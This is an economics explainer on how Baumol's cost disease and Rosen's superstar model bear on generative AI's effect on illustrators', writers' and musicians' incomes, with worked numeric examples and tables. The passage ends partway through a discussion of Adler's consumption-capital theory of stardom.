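# What cost disease and superstar economics predict about AI and creative workers' incomes

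## How creative workers earn money and what the forecast is about

Generative AI is software that produces images, text, music or video from a request, usually written in ordinary language. Since 2022 it has quickly and cheaply done some of the work that people used to pay illustrators, writers, designers and musicians to do. Forecasts of how this will affect their incomes often rest on two older economic models. Cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen described in 1966 with the performing arts in mind, explains why work that nobody can speed up grows expensive compared with everything else. The superstar model, which Sherwin Rosen published in 1981, explains why a few performers earn far more than colleagues who are almost as good.

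Together, the models allow for several outcomes. Creative income could become more concentrated among top earners if well-known creators use AI to serve even larger markets. If cheap tools let more people make things that sell, income could instead spread to a broad middle, meaning creators around the median who earn a meaningful part of their living from the work. Or income could shrink for most creators while the total amount of music, text and pictures keeps growing.

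Artists are hard to forecast for because pay explains less of what they do than it does for most workers. Cuntz (2018) gathered decades of research on the subject in *Creators' Income Situation in the Digital Age*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization. Artists are on average younger and better educated than the workforce as a whole, and they are more likely to be self-employed, unemployed or holding several jobs. Many older studies found that they earn 7 to 15 percent less than comparable workers, but one analysis of US census data found no real gap, and in Britain the median designer earned more than the national average.

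The economist David Throsby argues that artists stay in badly paid work because they value the time they spend making art. They take other jobs until they have covered a minimum living, then put the rest of their time into art. People who behave like this will not leave quickly when prices fall, which helps explain the persistent oversupply of artistic labor that Cuntz describes. Their other jobs also make total income a poor guide to the state of the market. Creative income, the money from the creative work itself, can fall by half while an artist's total income barely changes, because extra shifts in a café have made up the difference.

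### Commission, copies and presence

An illustrator who draws a cover for a publisher works on commission. The client asks for a particular piece and pays for it once, at a fixed price or by the hour. Cuntz notes that contracts on online platforms are usually work for hire, which gives the client the rights. Commission income is the number of jobs times the price per job, and the hours in a week limit the number of jobs. Staff designers and salaried writers are in much the same position, except that a single employer buys all their working hours.

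Novelists and recording artists sell copies of their work. Photographers in effect do the same when they place pictures in a stock library, a catalog of ready-made images that customers license for a fee. All of them do the work before anyone knows whether it will sell, and each further sale then costs almost nothing. The money often comes as royalties and is spread very unevenly among them. Royalties are only a small part of most artists' income, according to Cuntz, even though selling copies made Stephen King and Madonna rich.

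People pay for concerts, plays and dance to be in the room while the performers work, so each new audience needs a new performance. One performance can serve a full hall but not an unlimited crowd, because it gets worse as the room gets bigger. In *Superstars*, a chapter in a handbook of cultural economics, Schulze gives the example of a classical concert, which is more enjoyable in a medium-sized hall than in a football stadium.

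Many people sell in all of these ways. A cellist can play in an orchestra on Friday, record a film score for a fee on Monday and collect a little each year from an old album. The distinction still matters because an hour of work reaches a different number of customers in each case: one client for a commission, a hall for a concert, and anyone with a phone for a recording. Cost disease is strongest where the performer's time is the product and an hour of it can't be made to produce more, as on a stage, while the superstar effect is strongest where one performance can reach everybody.

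AI's effect on commissioned work is especially important to watch. A hand-drawn illustration, like a concert, takes about as long to produce as it did fifty years ago, and it serves one buyer. If an image generator cuts a week's drawing to an afternoon, a popular illustrator can accept many more clients. A single forecast for "artists" averages over markets in which the two models make different predictions.

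### The two models in words

Suppose that a string quartet needs four players and half an hour to perform a piece, just as it did two centuries ago. Factories now make far more per hour of labor than they did then, and factory wages have risen with output. Because the players could have taken other jobs, concert organizers have had to raise their pay too, without getting any more music for it. The cost of a concert therefore rises relative to the cost of a shirt. Economists call activities like the quartet's stagnant and activities like shirt-making progressive, and cost disease is the rise in the relative cost of the stagnant ones. The players' wages can grow even though their productivity does not, as long as audiences or donors keep paying. If they stop, so do the concerts. But if musicians will play for less than they could earn elsewhere, as Throsby's account of artists suggests, organizers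 don't have to match other wages in full. Part of the cost disease then takes the form of low pay for musicians instead of high ticket prices.

Rosen's model starts from the idea that most people would rather hear one excellent singer than several passable ones. Economists call this imperfect substitution, meaning that no number of lesser performances makes up for a better one. That alone would give better singers somewhat higher pay. Schulze explains that the enormous gaps appear with joint consumption, when one piece of work can serve many buyers at little extra cost. A slightly better singer whose recording can reach everyone collects a small premium from a huge number of people. In the basic model, the best artist ends up serving the whole market for recordings. Real markets have room for many stars because tastes differ and listeners like variety, which Rosen deliberately left out of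 the model.

The two models are compatible because cost disease concerns the price of a whole kind of work relative to other goods, while the superstar model concerns how the money is divided among the people who do that work. For example, theater tickets can keep getting more expensive while a handful of actors receive most of what audiences pay.

### Counting winners and losers

Creative income becomes more concentrated when the top share rises, meaning that a larger part of all creative income goes to the highest earners, often the top 1 percent. A lifted middle is a separate outcome. It requires that the median creator, who earns more than half of creators and less than the other half, has a higher income after inflation, and that at least as many people as before earn a meaningful part of their living from the work. Revenue per creator, which is total income divided by the number of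 creators, goes up in both cases, so a rise in it does not show which one has occurred.

The table shows the difference in a market of five illustrators. At the start, they earn a total of $125,000 a year. The other rows show possible outcomes after AI arrives.

| | Five incomes, in thousands of dollars | Total | Mean | Median | Top earner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50, 30, 20, 15, 10 | 125 | 25 | 20 | 40% |
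| Concentration | 100, 30, 14, 10, 6 | 160 | 32 | 14 | 63% |
| Lifted middle | 50, 36, 28, 20, 14 | 148 | 29.6 | 28 | 34% |
| Shrinkage | 40, 24, 16, 12, 8 | 100 | 20 | 16 | 40% |

With concentration, total and mean income both rise by 28 percent while the median falls by 30 percent. An industry body could truthfully announce that illustrators now earn more on average, even though three of the five would be poorer. With shrinkage, everyone loses a fifth of their income and the top share stays the same, so a researcher who looked only at inequality would miss the loss. Output may rise sharply even as income falls. If the five used to sell 1,000 pictures a year and now sell 2,000, revenue per picture has fallen from $125 to $50. Economists call a fall in revenue per work dilution when the number of works grows faster than spending on them.

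The number of people counted affects the median and the average as much as their incomes do. Suppose that after the concentration in the table the two lowest earners give up. The remaining incomes are $100,000, $30,000 and $14,000, so the median rises to $30,000, well above where it started, although their departure raised nobody's income. New entrants have the opposite effect. If four beginners join the original five and earn $5,000 each, the median drops from $20,000 to $10,000 and revenue per creator from $25,000 to about $16,000, even though the original five earn as much as before. AI may well drive experienced people out and draw beginners in during the same year. The safest evidence therefore follows the same people over time and also counts who entered and who left. Few data sets allow that. A freelance platform's records, for example, show what an illustrator earned on the platform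 but not from clients elsewhere.

### Elasticity, comparison groups and exposure

When creative work gets cheaper, whether the people who make it earn more or less depends first on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage increase in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. If portraits become 10 percent cheaper and customers order 20 percent more of them, the elasticity is 2 and total spending rises by 8 percent. If they order only 5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5 and spending falls by 5.5 percent. When demand is elastic, meaning the figure is above one, lower prices raise total spending, but the extra money may go to newcomers, to a few stars or to the companies that sell the AI.

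Many researchers use difference-in-differences to separate AI's effect from other changes happening at the same time. They take the change in a group that AI affected and subtract the change in a similar group that it did not affect. If orders for anime pictures fall by 10 percent after an image generator appears, while orders for other styles rise by 5 percent, the estimated effect is a fall of 15 percentage points. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studies a case unusually well suited to this method. Someone leaked an advanced image generator without warning, and it cut the cost of anime-style pictures compared with other genres on China's leading platform for commissioned art.

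The method assumes that without AI both groups would have changed in the same way, and that AI did not affect the comparison group. The second assumption is doubtful in art markets. Customers who switch from oil-style portraits to newly cheap anime reduce orders in the comparison group, so the subtraction counts their switch twice. An effect that hits both groups equally, such as a general loss of interest in paying for pictures, cancels out of the estimate.

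To compare occupations, researchers use AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. If a model can help with six of a copywriter's ten tasks and one of a dancer's ten, their scores are 0.6 and 0.1. Researchers also classify job advertisements by exposure. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes work that sorted posts on a freelance platform into clusters such as writing, software development and graphic design, then classified the clusters by exposure.

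A high score can mean that AI is a useful tool for the worker or a rival, so it does not show that the worker is about to lose the job. A copywriter may use AI to draft faster and take on more clients, or may lose clients who use the model's copy instead. AI can also compete with creative workers when nobody sells its output. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) documents people who have language models write stories for them and repeatedly rework the same story. If these people buy fewer novels as a result, which the paper leaves open, authors lose income that no other author gains.

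### When the tools arrived

Most studies of the subject compare the months before and after a particular release, and the earliest of these releases were image generators. Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion to the public on August 22, 2022. Unlike similar models, it was released in full, so anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home, as Willison (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. The license allowed commercial use, and the model needed about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Midjourney and DALL-E 2, two other image generators that freelance studies use as starting points, opened to the public the same year. For drawings in anime and manga styles, the usual date is October 2022, when NovelAI launched its image generator. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*,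 a study of the art-sharing site Pixiv, uses that month as its dividing line.

For text, the date is November 30, 2022, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. OpenAI (2022) made it free at first and admitted that it was wordy and overused certain phrases. The date is useful to researchers because hardly anyone expected the release, so freelancers and clients had no time to adjust beforehand. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), for instance, uses job posts, bids and transactions from a large freelance platform between September 2021 and August 2023. Only the last nine months come after ChatGPT's release, so estimates from such a period measure the effects of an early and fairly clumsy tool that freelancers and clients were just discovering.

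The tools of late 2026 are much stronger. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The music models described in Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) turn text, audio, pictures or video into a song and can change a single word of the lyric. Faisal (2026) reported in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* that MAGI-2, a video model from the Chinese company Sand.ai, produces 30 seconds of footage with dialogue, sound effects and music in one pass. For prose, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had language models and 28 writers from master of fine arts programs imitate acclaimed authors. Lay judges consistently preferred the AI text. Expert judges chose the human text 82.7 percent of the time when the models had only instructions and examples, but chose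 the AI text 62 percent of the time once the models had been trained on each author's complete works.

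## Cost disease, from the string quartet to the AI-assisted studio

American orchestras, theaters and dance companies were short of money in the 1960s, even while commentators were celebrating a "cultural explosion." The Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, backed a study by two Princeton economists, Baumol and Bowen, to explain why. In *On the Performing Arts* (1965; reprint 1975), they asked whether the cause was historical accidents, bad management or something more basic in the economy.

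In *Performing Arts* (1966), William Baumol and William Bowen attributed the rising relative cost of live performance to productivity growth in the rest of the economy. American output per hour of work had risen by about 2 percent a year for half a century, but live performance could not keep up because "the end product is the labor of the performer." Peter Albin, an economist at New York University, warned in a review that the book's many statistics could distract readers from this argument. Better statistics might give readers hope for a brighter future, but they would not make a string quartet more productive.

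### Two sectors and one wage

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) turned the argument into a model of a whole economy, sorting activities by the role labor plays in them. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of labor went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting those hours. In teaching, people judge quality partly by how much of a teacher's time each student gets, and a class of 50 alarms them. Baumol thought the difference was a matter of degree, but insisted that it came from the nature of the activity and that better management couldn't remove it.

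Suppose, then, that an hour of labor in the stagnant sector always produces the same amount, a. In the progressive sector an hour produces b at the start, and that amount grows at a constant rate r. If L₁ and L₂ are the hours worked in the stagnant and the progressive sector, their outputs after t years are

Y₁ = aL₁ and Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ

where eʳᵗ is the factor by which something grows in t years at the continuous rate r. Both sectors pay the same hourly wage. It keeps pace with output per hour in the progressive sector, so it rises from W at the start to Weʳᵗ. Labor is the only cost, and each sector's wage bill divided by its output gives the cost of one unit:

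C₁ = Weʳᵗ/a and C₂ = W/b

In the progressive sector, higher output per worker offsets higher pay, so unit cost stays constant. In the stagnant sector, nothing offsets the raises, so unit cost grows at rate r without limit. The wage doesn't appear in the ratio of the two costs, C₁/C₂ = (b/a)eʳᵗ, so relative cost rises at rate r whatever path money wages follow, as long as both sectors pay the same.

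One of Baumol's examples was a half-hour horn quintet. Leaving rehearsals aside, five players working half an hour each supply two and a half hours of labor, which costs $50 at $20 an hour. Suppose a shirt factory pays the same wage and each worker makes two shirts an hour, at $10 each. After 35 years of 2 percent productivity growth, each worker makes four shirts an hour and the wage has risen to $40. A shirt still costs $10, but the quintet now costs $100, the price of ten shirts instead of five, even though nobody has wasted money or played worse. If AI raised productivity growth in the rest of the economy to 5 percent, the same doubling would take about 14 years.

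Over centuries, the gap in productivity becomes huge. In *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, Baumol estimated that a watchmaker's yearly output had grown more than a hundredfold in three hundred years, while violinists' output had probably not even doubled, although jets had made their travel much faster. That comparison covers only live performance, and Baumol recognized that recordings and broadcasts had made violinists far more productive.

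### How much people go on buying

Higher costs alone do not determine how much of the stagnant product people buy, and Baumol worked out two cases. If people always spend the same fraction of their money on it, its output falls toward zero relative to that of the progressive sector. If they keep buying the two products in the same proportion, perhaps because a government subsidizes the expensive one, workers have to keep moving into the stagnant sector. In this second case, if productivity in the progressive sector grows 2 percent a year, a stagnant sector that began with a tenth of the labor force would have 18 percent of it after 35 years and 31 percent after 70. Growth of the whole economy would slow from 1.8 percent a year to 1.4 percent over the 70 years, because a rising share of workers would be in the sector where productivity does not grow.

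The horn quintet shows how this affects musicians. Suppose the residents of a town earn $10 million a year and spend 1 percent of it, $100,000, on 2,000 performances at $50 each. Thirty-five years later they earn $20 million and each performance costs $100. Assume that with twice the income they would have bought twice as many performances, 4,000, if the price had stayed at $50. The table shows how many they buy at $100 for different price elasticities of demand.

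| | Performances a year | Spending | Share of the town's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,000 | $100,000 | 1.0% |
| After 35 years, elasticity 0.5 | 2,828 | $283,000 | 1.4% |
| After 35 years, elasticity 1 | 2,000 | $200,000 | 1.0% |
| After 35 years, elasticity 2 | 1,000 | $100,000 | 0.5% |

In all three cases, cost disease raises the price of a performance by the same amount, and the players' hourly pay doubles. With inelastic demand, there is also 41 percent more work for them, and together they earn almost three times as much as before. With an elasticity of 2, they have half as much work, and their combined income is the same as it was 35 years earlier, although the town has become twice as rich.

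Baumol expected to see both patterns. Families kept paying for college because attractive jobs increasingly required a degree, but they could more easily do without fine pottery, hand-worked furniture or a night at the theater. He predicted that some of these would disappear or shrink into a luxury trade, while others would depend on donations or be left to amateurs, who in many fields were a poor substitute for professionals. Even the luxury trade might not be profitable, since Baumol had heard that firms making fine glassware earned little from it despite very high prices and kept making it mainly for prestige.

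### Substitutes and the American record

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, checked these predictions against data on US industries from 1948 to 2001. Technologically stagnant industries' prices rose and their output fell, relative to other industries. Their share of total spending still rose, which slowed overall productivity growth. This is what we would expect if demand for most stagnant products is inelastic or grows strongly with income, but an economy-wide average is weak evidence about any particular kind of creative work.

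Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, studied 63 US industries from 1949 to 2019. They use "cost disease" to mean the drag on the whole economy's growth, rather than the rise in relative costs. They estimate that the movement of activity into industries with slow productivity growth took 0.24 percentage points a year off the growth of total factor productivity, which measures output per combined unit of labor and capital. Without that movement, they estimate, productivity in 2019 would have been 18 percent higher.

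They expect the drag to be smaller in the future. Services already make up about four-fifths of the US economy, so growth now depends mostly on how people choose among services. Fast-improving and slow-improving services turn out to be substitutes, so households switch toward the fast-improving ones as these get cheaper. In the model, stagnant services whose productivity grows too slowly lose so many customers that their share of the economy shrinks toward zero, even though people want more of these services as they get richer.

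That helps economic growth but hurts anyone who sells a stagnant service. Their work still becomes more expensive relative to other things, but buyers respond by buying something else. Duernecker and colleagues compare very broad groups of services, so they can't show how readily a publisher would replace an illustrator with an image generator. Still, their result makes it unsafe to assume that work that can't be sped up will account for a growing share of spending.

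The ease of substitution can also change. *Beware Arguments from Cost Disease* (Coey, 2025) argues that when productivity soars in one sector and stagnates in another, inventors have a strong incentive to find substitutes for the expensive product. Coey finds it somewhat ironic that Baumol's standard example was a string quartet, since recordings have become a pretty good substitute for hearing one live. Albin had seen this weakness in the 1960s. Film, broadcasting and recording reached vastly more people per hour of performance than the stage did, and competed with it for technicians as well as customers. Every improvement in the sound of records weakened the concert hall's position. Image generators are now improving as substitutes for illustrators' work in much the same way, but faster.

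### When the slow part takes over the budget

Unlike the quintet and the shirt factory, much creative work is a mixture of tasks, and AI speeds up some of them more than others. As the fast-improving part of such an activity gets cheaper, the slow-improving part makes up more and more of the cost, until the activity as a whole behaves almost like a stagnant one. Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985) called this asymptotic stagnancy in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*.

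Computing was an early example. Hardware prices plummeted, and the share of computing budgets spent on software and other labor-intensive work rose from perhaps 20 percent to about 80 percent during the 1970s, according to estimates Baumol repeated from the 1985 article. He expected the same pattern in the mass media, noting in *The Arts in the "New Economy"* (2006) that the handicraft part of their work eventually tends to dominate their budgets.

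If a job initially needs x hours of work that shrink at rate g and y hours that stay fixed, it takes xe⁻ᵍᵗ + y hours after t years. The total can't fall below y, however large g is.

Suppose a book cover takes an illustrator 20 hours, with 16 spent on drawing and coloring and 4 on discussing the brief, choosing among ideas and judging the result. If AI cuts the drawing and coloring time by 90 percent, to 1.6 hours, the whole job takes 5.6 hours. Briefing and judgment rise from 20 percent of the work to 71 percent. At $50 an hour, the labor cost of the cover falls from $1,000 to $280. Further improvements in AI drawing could save at most another $80, because the 4 hours of briefing and judgment would still cost $200.

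From then on, the cost of a cover rises with wages again, but slowly. If execution stayed at 1.6 hours and wages rose 2 percent a year, the cost would take about 64 years to return to $1,000. Over any period that matters to a working illustrator, the one-time drop is far more important than the cost disease that follows it. The 4 hours could also grow, because a client who used to choose among three sketches may ask for thirty once they cost almost nothing, and someone has to review them all.

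Machines may be able to speed up judgment too. Preston and Sparviero (2009), in *Creative Inputs as the Cause of Baumol's Cost Disease*, argued that new technology could not replace certain contributions, including original ideas and solutions to ill-defined problems. They found that making media content was stagnant, while distributing and exhibiting it was progressive. That was a reasonable reading before generative AI, but it is much less secure now that expert judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment have preferred the work of specially trained models to that of human writers. However, those models were imitating known authors, which is a better-defined problem than deciding what a new novel's cover should look like.

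If AI also cuts briefing and judgment by 90 percent, the cover takes 2 hours, 1.6 of execution and 0.4 of judgment, and costs $100. Because software now speeds up both parts, making covers has become a progressive activity like making shirts, and its cost can keep falling as long as the software improves. An illustrator would need ten times as many covers as before to fill a working week. The publisher's art director might also do the remaining 2 hours of work without hiring anyone. Illustrators would then depend on buyers who care that a particular person made the picture.

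### Whether artists' pay rises too

At best, cost disease lets artists' pay keep up with other workers' pay. People sometimes infer from it that AI will make artists better paid, because machines will make most things cheap and human creative work relatively expensive. The two-sector model gives this some support, since the quintet's hourly pay doubled in 35 years, but everyone else's pay doubled too. The players got their raise because they could have gone to work in the shirt factory, because the factory was paying more every year, and because audiences put up with ticket prices that had doubled. AI could interfere with all three of these conditions.

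Baumol assumed that workers, including musicians, can move between sectors in the long run, so pay in one sector can't lag behind indefinitely unless the activity is dying out. Rushton, in *B is for Baumol & Bowen*, adds that people weigh the wage together with the training a job requires and the quality of life it offers, and gravitate to the better deal overall. Musicians who accept 70 percent of the factory wage because they love playing could still see their pay rise at the same rate as other people's.

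Artists with a day job are a harder case for the theory. Cowen and Tabarrok (2000) observe that the literature on cost disease typically treats artists as if only money motivated them. Artists of the kind Throsby describes respond differently to a raise in their other job. Suppose a painter needs $400 a week and earns it in a warehouse. If the wage rises from $20 an hour to $40, the painter works 10 hours a week there instead of 20 and spends the other 10 in the studio. The raise increases the supply of paintings, which tends to push their price down. Cost disease theory predicts instead that better pay elsewhere will draw artists out of the arts until those who remain can charge more.

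AI is also changing the jobs that artists might leave for. An illustrator who can't find enough commissions might turn to web design or copywriting, but AI can do part of that work too. If AI lowers pay in both kinds of work, the threat to leave does little to raise artists' pay.

Pay elsewhere may not rise at all, even in a booming economy. ArtsJournal's *Orchestras and cost disease* (2014) points out that there is no cost disease if wages are stagnant across the economy. The wage drops out of Baumol's ratio, so his result seems to hold even then. The two accounts differ over who receives the gains from higher productivity. Labor is the only cost in Baumol's model, so if wages stood still, shirts would get cheaper and a horn player could buy more of them. If the factory's owners instead keep the price at $10 and take the gain as profit, the wage stays at $20 and the quintet is still worth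 only five shirts. An AI boom could likewise fail to raise artists' pay if its proceeds went mainly to the owners of chips and models.

Losing buyers would be worse. Baumol suggested in 2006 that photography had taken customers away from portrait painters, because people who wanted an accurate likeness no longer had to pay for a handmade one, and that this helped push painters toward abstraction. He called the idea conjecture, but it fits the model. An oil portrait took as long to paint as ever, so its cost kept rising relative to manufactured goods, but this didn't help painters who had lost their customers.

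### Who can afford the higher price

Baumol was nevertheless fairly cheerful about cost disease. In an interview in *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, he said he believed it could become benign once people understood it. He argued in *The Arts in the "New Economy"* that productivity growth brings both the disease and the means to pay for it. For most of history, productivity hardly grew in any activity, so there were no large differences in growth to drive relative costs apart. A society that has developed those differences also produces more per hour in almost everything it does, so it can have more of everything, including concerts, if it chooses to spend its income that way.

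The quintet example supports Baumol's argument. A performance costs two and a half hours' wages at the start and still does 35 years later, while a shirt falls from half an hour's wages to a quarter of an hour's. Baumol thinks people who conclude that society must cut back on music suffer from a kind of money illusion, because they notice that the price of a performance has doubled but forget that incomes have doubled too.

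This is true of the town as a whole and of any household whose pay has kept up. For someone still earning $20 an hour, the performance now costs five hours' wages. Growth also leaves open the question of who will pay for the arts. Albin suggested taxing the revenues of broadcasting, recording and other progressive media to support live performance, so that the industries putting pressure on the stage would help finance it. He agreed with Baumol and Bowen that the sums were negligible for a national government.

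Audiences had been less willing to spend the money themselves. Baumol and Bowen adjusted the figures behind the "cultural explosion" for inflation, income and population, and found that most of the growth disappeared. As Americans grew richer, they spent more on live performance in total, but a smaller share of each additional dollar of income.

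## The superstar model

Cost disease can explain why concert tickets get more expensive, but not why one pianist earns far more than another. Sherwin Rosen tried to explain that gap in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Rosen noted that the market for classical music had never been larger, yet only a few hundred people worked as full-time soloists on any given instrument. The handful at the top had very large incomes and earned substantially more than those in the second rank, though most listeners would notice only minor differences between them if they didn't know who was playing. In Rosen's model, such gaps appear even when every buyer judges talent correctly and looks for the best deal.

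### What buyers will pay

Let q stand for a singer's talent, measured so that one performance by a singer with a talent of 4 is worth as much to a listener as two by a singer with a talent of 2. Each performance costs the listener the ticket price, p, plus a fixed cost, s, for the time and trouble of going, which is the same whoever sings. Listeners compare singers by the full cost per unit of talent, (p + s)/q. A singer who offers worse value than the others sells nothing and has to cut the price. Competition therefore brings every singer who has an audience to the same full cost per unit of talent, v:

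(p + s)/q = v, so p = vq − s

If v and s are both $10, the singer with a talent of 2 can charge $10 and the singer with a talent of 4 can charge $30. The better singer is twice as talented but charges three times as much. Both are equally good value, because $40 in money and time buys either one evening with the better singer or two with the other. If s were zero, the prices would be $20 and $40, in proportion to talent.

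As Schulze points out, imperfect substitution enters Rosen's model only through this fixed cost. Two mediocre concerts take up two evenings, so people whose evenings are valuable will pay extra for a single good concert.

### How income rises with talent

The singer chooses how many listeners to serve, m, and pays the cost of serving them, C(m). The singer's income is

R = (vq − s)m − C(m)

Each extra listener brings in vq − s. Suppose the cost of adding a listener rises as the audience grows, because extra shows are tiring and require more travel. The singer should then expand until serving the next listener costs as much as the ticket brings in. A more talented singer gets more for each ticket, and so should expand further. Talent therefore raises both the price and the size of the audience, and income depends on their product.

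In the simplest case, s is zero and costs are quadratic, C(m) = cm²/2, where c determines how quickly they rise. One more listener costs cm to serve, so the most profitable audience size is m = vq/c. Ticket revenue is v²q²/c. Half of it covers costs, and the singer keeps the other half, v²q²/(2c). Income is therefore proportional to q². A singer with twice the talent earns four times as much, and one who is 10 percent more talented earns 21 percent more.

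A positive s makes pay rise more steeply with talent. The singers in the earlier example charge $10 and $30. If we count listeners in thousands and set c to 1, the ten-thousandth listener costs $10 to serve and the thirty-thousandth costs $30. The lesser singer serves 10,000 people and keeps $50,000 after costs. The better singer, who is twice as talented, serves 30,000 and keeps $450,000, which is nine times as much.

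Crowding can have a similar effect. Rosen's model also allows for performances that get worse as the audience grows. Suppose that s and all other costs are zero, but an audience of m lowers the quality of the show from q to q − m/q. Dividing by q means that a crowd does less harm when the performer is better, perhaps because a great singer can hold the attention of a large hall. The most profitable audience is then q²/2, and income is vq³/4. Doubling talent doubles the price and quadruples the audience, so income rises eightfold. If the loss from crowding is m/q² instead, the audience grows eightfold and income sixteenfold.

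A recording removes both limits, since another listener costs almost nothing and doesn't spoil it for the rest. This is pure joint consumption, and in Rosen's model the best seller then serves everyone. How much that seller earns depends on the runner-up, who would rather sell for next to nothing than not sell at all. If the runner-up's price is zero, the highest price the star can charge without losing the audience is

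p = s(q₁/q₂ − 1)

where q₁ is the star's talent and q₂ the runner-up's. Suppose that the two hours it takes to watch a film are worth $20 to a viewer. A film that is 5 percent better than its closest rival can charge $1 even if the rival is free. With ten million viewers, that makes $10 million for the better film and nothing for the other. If the two were equally good, price competition would leave the winner with no more than an ordinary income.

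### Steep pay and concentrated sales

Imperfect substitution makes pay rise steeply with talent, and joint consumption concentrates sales among a few sellers, though economists often present the two as a pair. A sought-after portrait painter, who must paint each customer separately, can charge ten times the usual fee but still paint only twenty portraits a year, so the other customers go to other painters.

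Perri (2014), in *Substitution and Superstars*, objects that Rosen's original model does not require imperfect substitutes. The simplest case above, where s is zero, supports this. Two performances by the lesser singer fully replace one by a singer twice as good, yet the better singer still earns four times as much. Income rises faster than talent because more talented people sell more. Ticket prices rise only linearly with talent, as long as all buyers have the same s.

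Perri wanted to explain why the price of a single job might also rise faster and faster with talent. The best surgeons and lawyers are very highly paid, even though they can't serve thousands of people at once. According to figures Perri takes from Robert Frank and Philip Cook, the real earnings of the best-paid American dentists tripled between 1979 and 1989, while the average dentist's earnings barely rose.

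In Perri's own model, each worker has some chance of succeeding at a task, and a client can hire several to improve the odds. If one worker succeeds with probability a, at least one of n independent workers succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. A star who succeeds with probability b is worth as much as a team with the same chance of success, so the number of ordinary workers needed to replace the star is

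n = ln(1 − b)/ln(1 − a)

Suppose a publisher needs a book cover that works, and a star illustrator delivers one 90 percent of the time. Matching that reliability with illustrators who each succeed 80 percent of the time takes n = 1.43 of them, so the publisher should pay each about 70 percent of the star's fee. The star therefore earns 43 percent more for succeeding 12.5 percent more often. An illustrator with a 60 percent success rate is two-thirds as reliable as the star but earns about 40 percent as much. This example fits commissioned art better than Rosen's recordings do, because the star's higher fee doesn't depend on selling copies or serving a larger market.

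Perri's objection is weaker for pure joint consumption. If s were zero in the film example, the better film couldn't charge anything if a rival film were free, because viewers could make up for the free film's lower quality by watching more. In that case, the star can be rich as well as popular only if substitution is imperfect in some way.

Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, showed that superstar effects can arise without imperfect substitution or a low cost of serving more buyers. In live music, nobody can play more than a small fraction of the world's concerts, but the best musicians still earn far more than the rest because stronger demand gives them both higher prices and more sales.

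### When serving more buyers gets cheaper

The forecast for AI depends on what happens in Rosen's model when the cost of reaching buyers falls. Every seller wants to serve more people, so supply grows, prices fall, and sellers work on a larger scale. If demand is elastic enough, the extra sales outweigh the lower prices, and incomes rise and become more concentrated at the top. Less talented people may also enter. If demand is inelastic, buyers don't want enough extra performances to keep everyone in work, so the least talented sellers leave. The incomes of those who remain could rise or fall.

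An example shows where the ambiguity comes from. A market has one star, with a talent of 4, and twelve other singers, each with a talent of 2. Prices and costs start at the values used earlier, and then the cost of serving any given audience halves. The elasticities in the table refer to v, the full cost of a unit of talent.

| | Other singers | Ticket prices (others, star) | Income of each other singer | Star's income | Star's share |
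|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | $10, $30 | $50,000 | $450,000 | 43% |
| Elasticity 3, nobody enters | 12 | $7.40, $24.70 | $54,000 | $611,000 | 48% |
| Elasticity 0.5, nobody leaves | 12 | $5.20, $20.40 | $27,000 | $416,000 | 56% |
| Elasticity 0.5, five leave | 7 | $7.00, $24.10 | $50,000 | $580,000 | 63% |

With elastic demand, the star's income rises by 36 percent and the others' by 8 percent. With inelastic demand and nobody leaving, the star's income falls by about 8 percent and the others' by 46 percent, because a lower v cuts the price of a cheap ticket by a larger fraction than the price of an expensive one. But if the other singers can earn about $50,000 in another job, five of them leave. Their departure keeps prices from falling as far, and the star ends up earning more than before. The star's share rises in all three cases, so we can't tell from a growing top share alone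 whether demand was elastic or whether the other singers are better off.

Whether struggling artists leave therefore matters to the star too. Frank and Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that stars' incomes draw too many people into the arts and sports. Rosen replied in a review that people learn their odds quickly and quit when the odds are poor. Throsby's account of artists suggests that many would stay, as in the third row of the table.

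The effects may also change as the technology improves. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002) describes a model by Michele Boldrin and David Levine in which cheaper copying at first raises all entertainers' pay at the same rate. Further improvements crowd out the least efficient entertainers, and eventually the superstar captures the whole market. If AI follows this pattern, a study of its first years could find gains for all creative workers, even though most would later be crowded out.

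In Rosen's model, growth in the number of buyers raises v instead of lowering it. All existing sellers earn more, less talented people enter, and the most talented gain the most. Economists have since tested this prediction on the spread of television. When s rises, for example because people's time becomes more valuable, buyers choose fewer but better performances, which also favors the most talented and pushes some of the others out of the market.

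### Stars among equals

Rosen took differences in talent as given. The economist Moshe Adler proposed in 1985 that stars may be no more talented than many artists who never become famous. Adler restates the theory in *Stardom and Talent* (2005) and compares it with Rosen's.

Adler assumes that people enjoy an artist's work more when they know more about it. They learn by listening, by talking with friends and by reading about the artist, and it is much easier to find friends to talk with and things to read if the artist is popular. Economists call this accumulated knowledge consumption capital. Suppose several singers are equally good and listeners first choose among them at random. One singer happens to get a few more fans than the rest, which makes that singer slightly more rewarding to follow. Other listeners switch, and the small lead can grow into stardom. Artists may also try to create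 the lead themselves, for instance by buying copies of their own book to get it onto the bestseller list.

For example, suppose a listener values an evening with any of ten equally good singers at $5, plus $1 for every 10 percent of the listener's friends who follow the same singer. Once 60 percent of those friends follow one singer, that singer is worth $11 to the listener, while an equally good unknown is still worth $5. The star can charge almost $6 more than the unknown without losing this listener.

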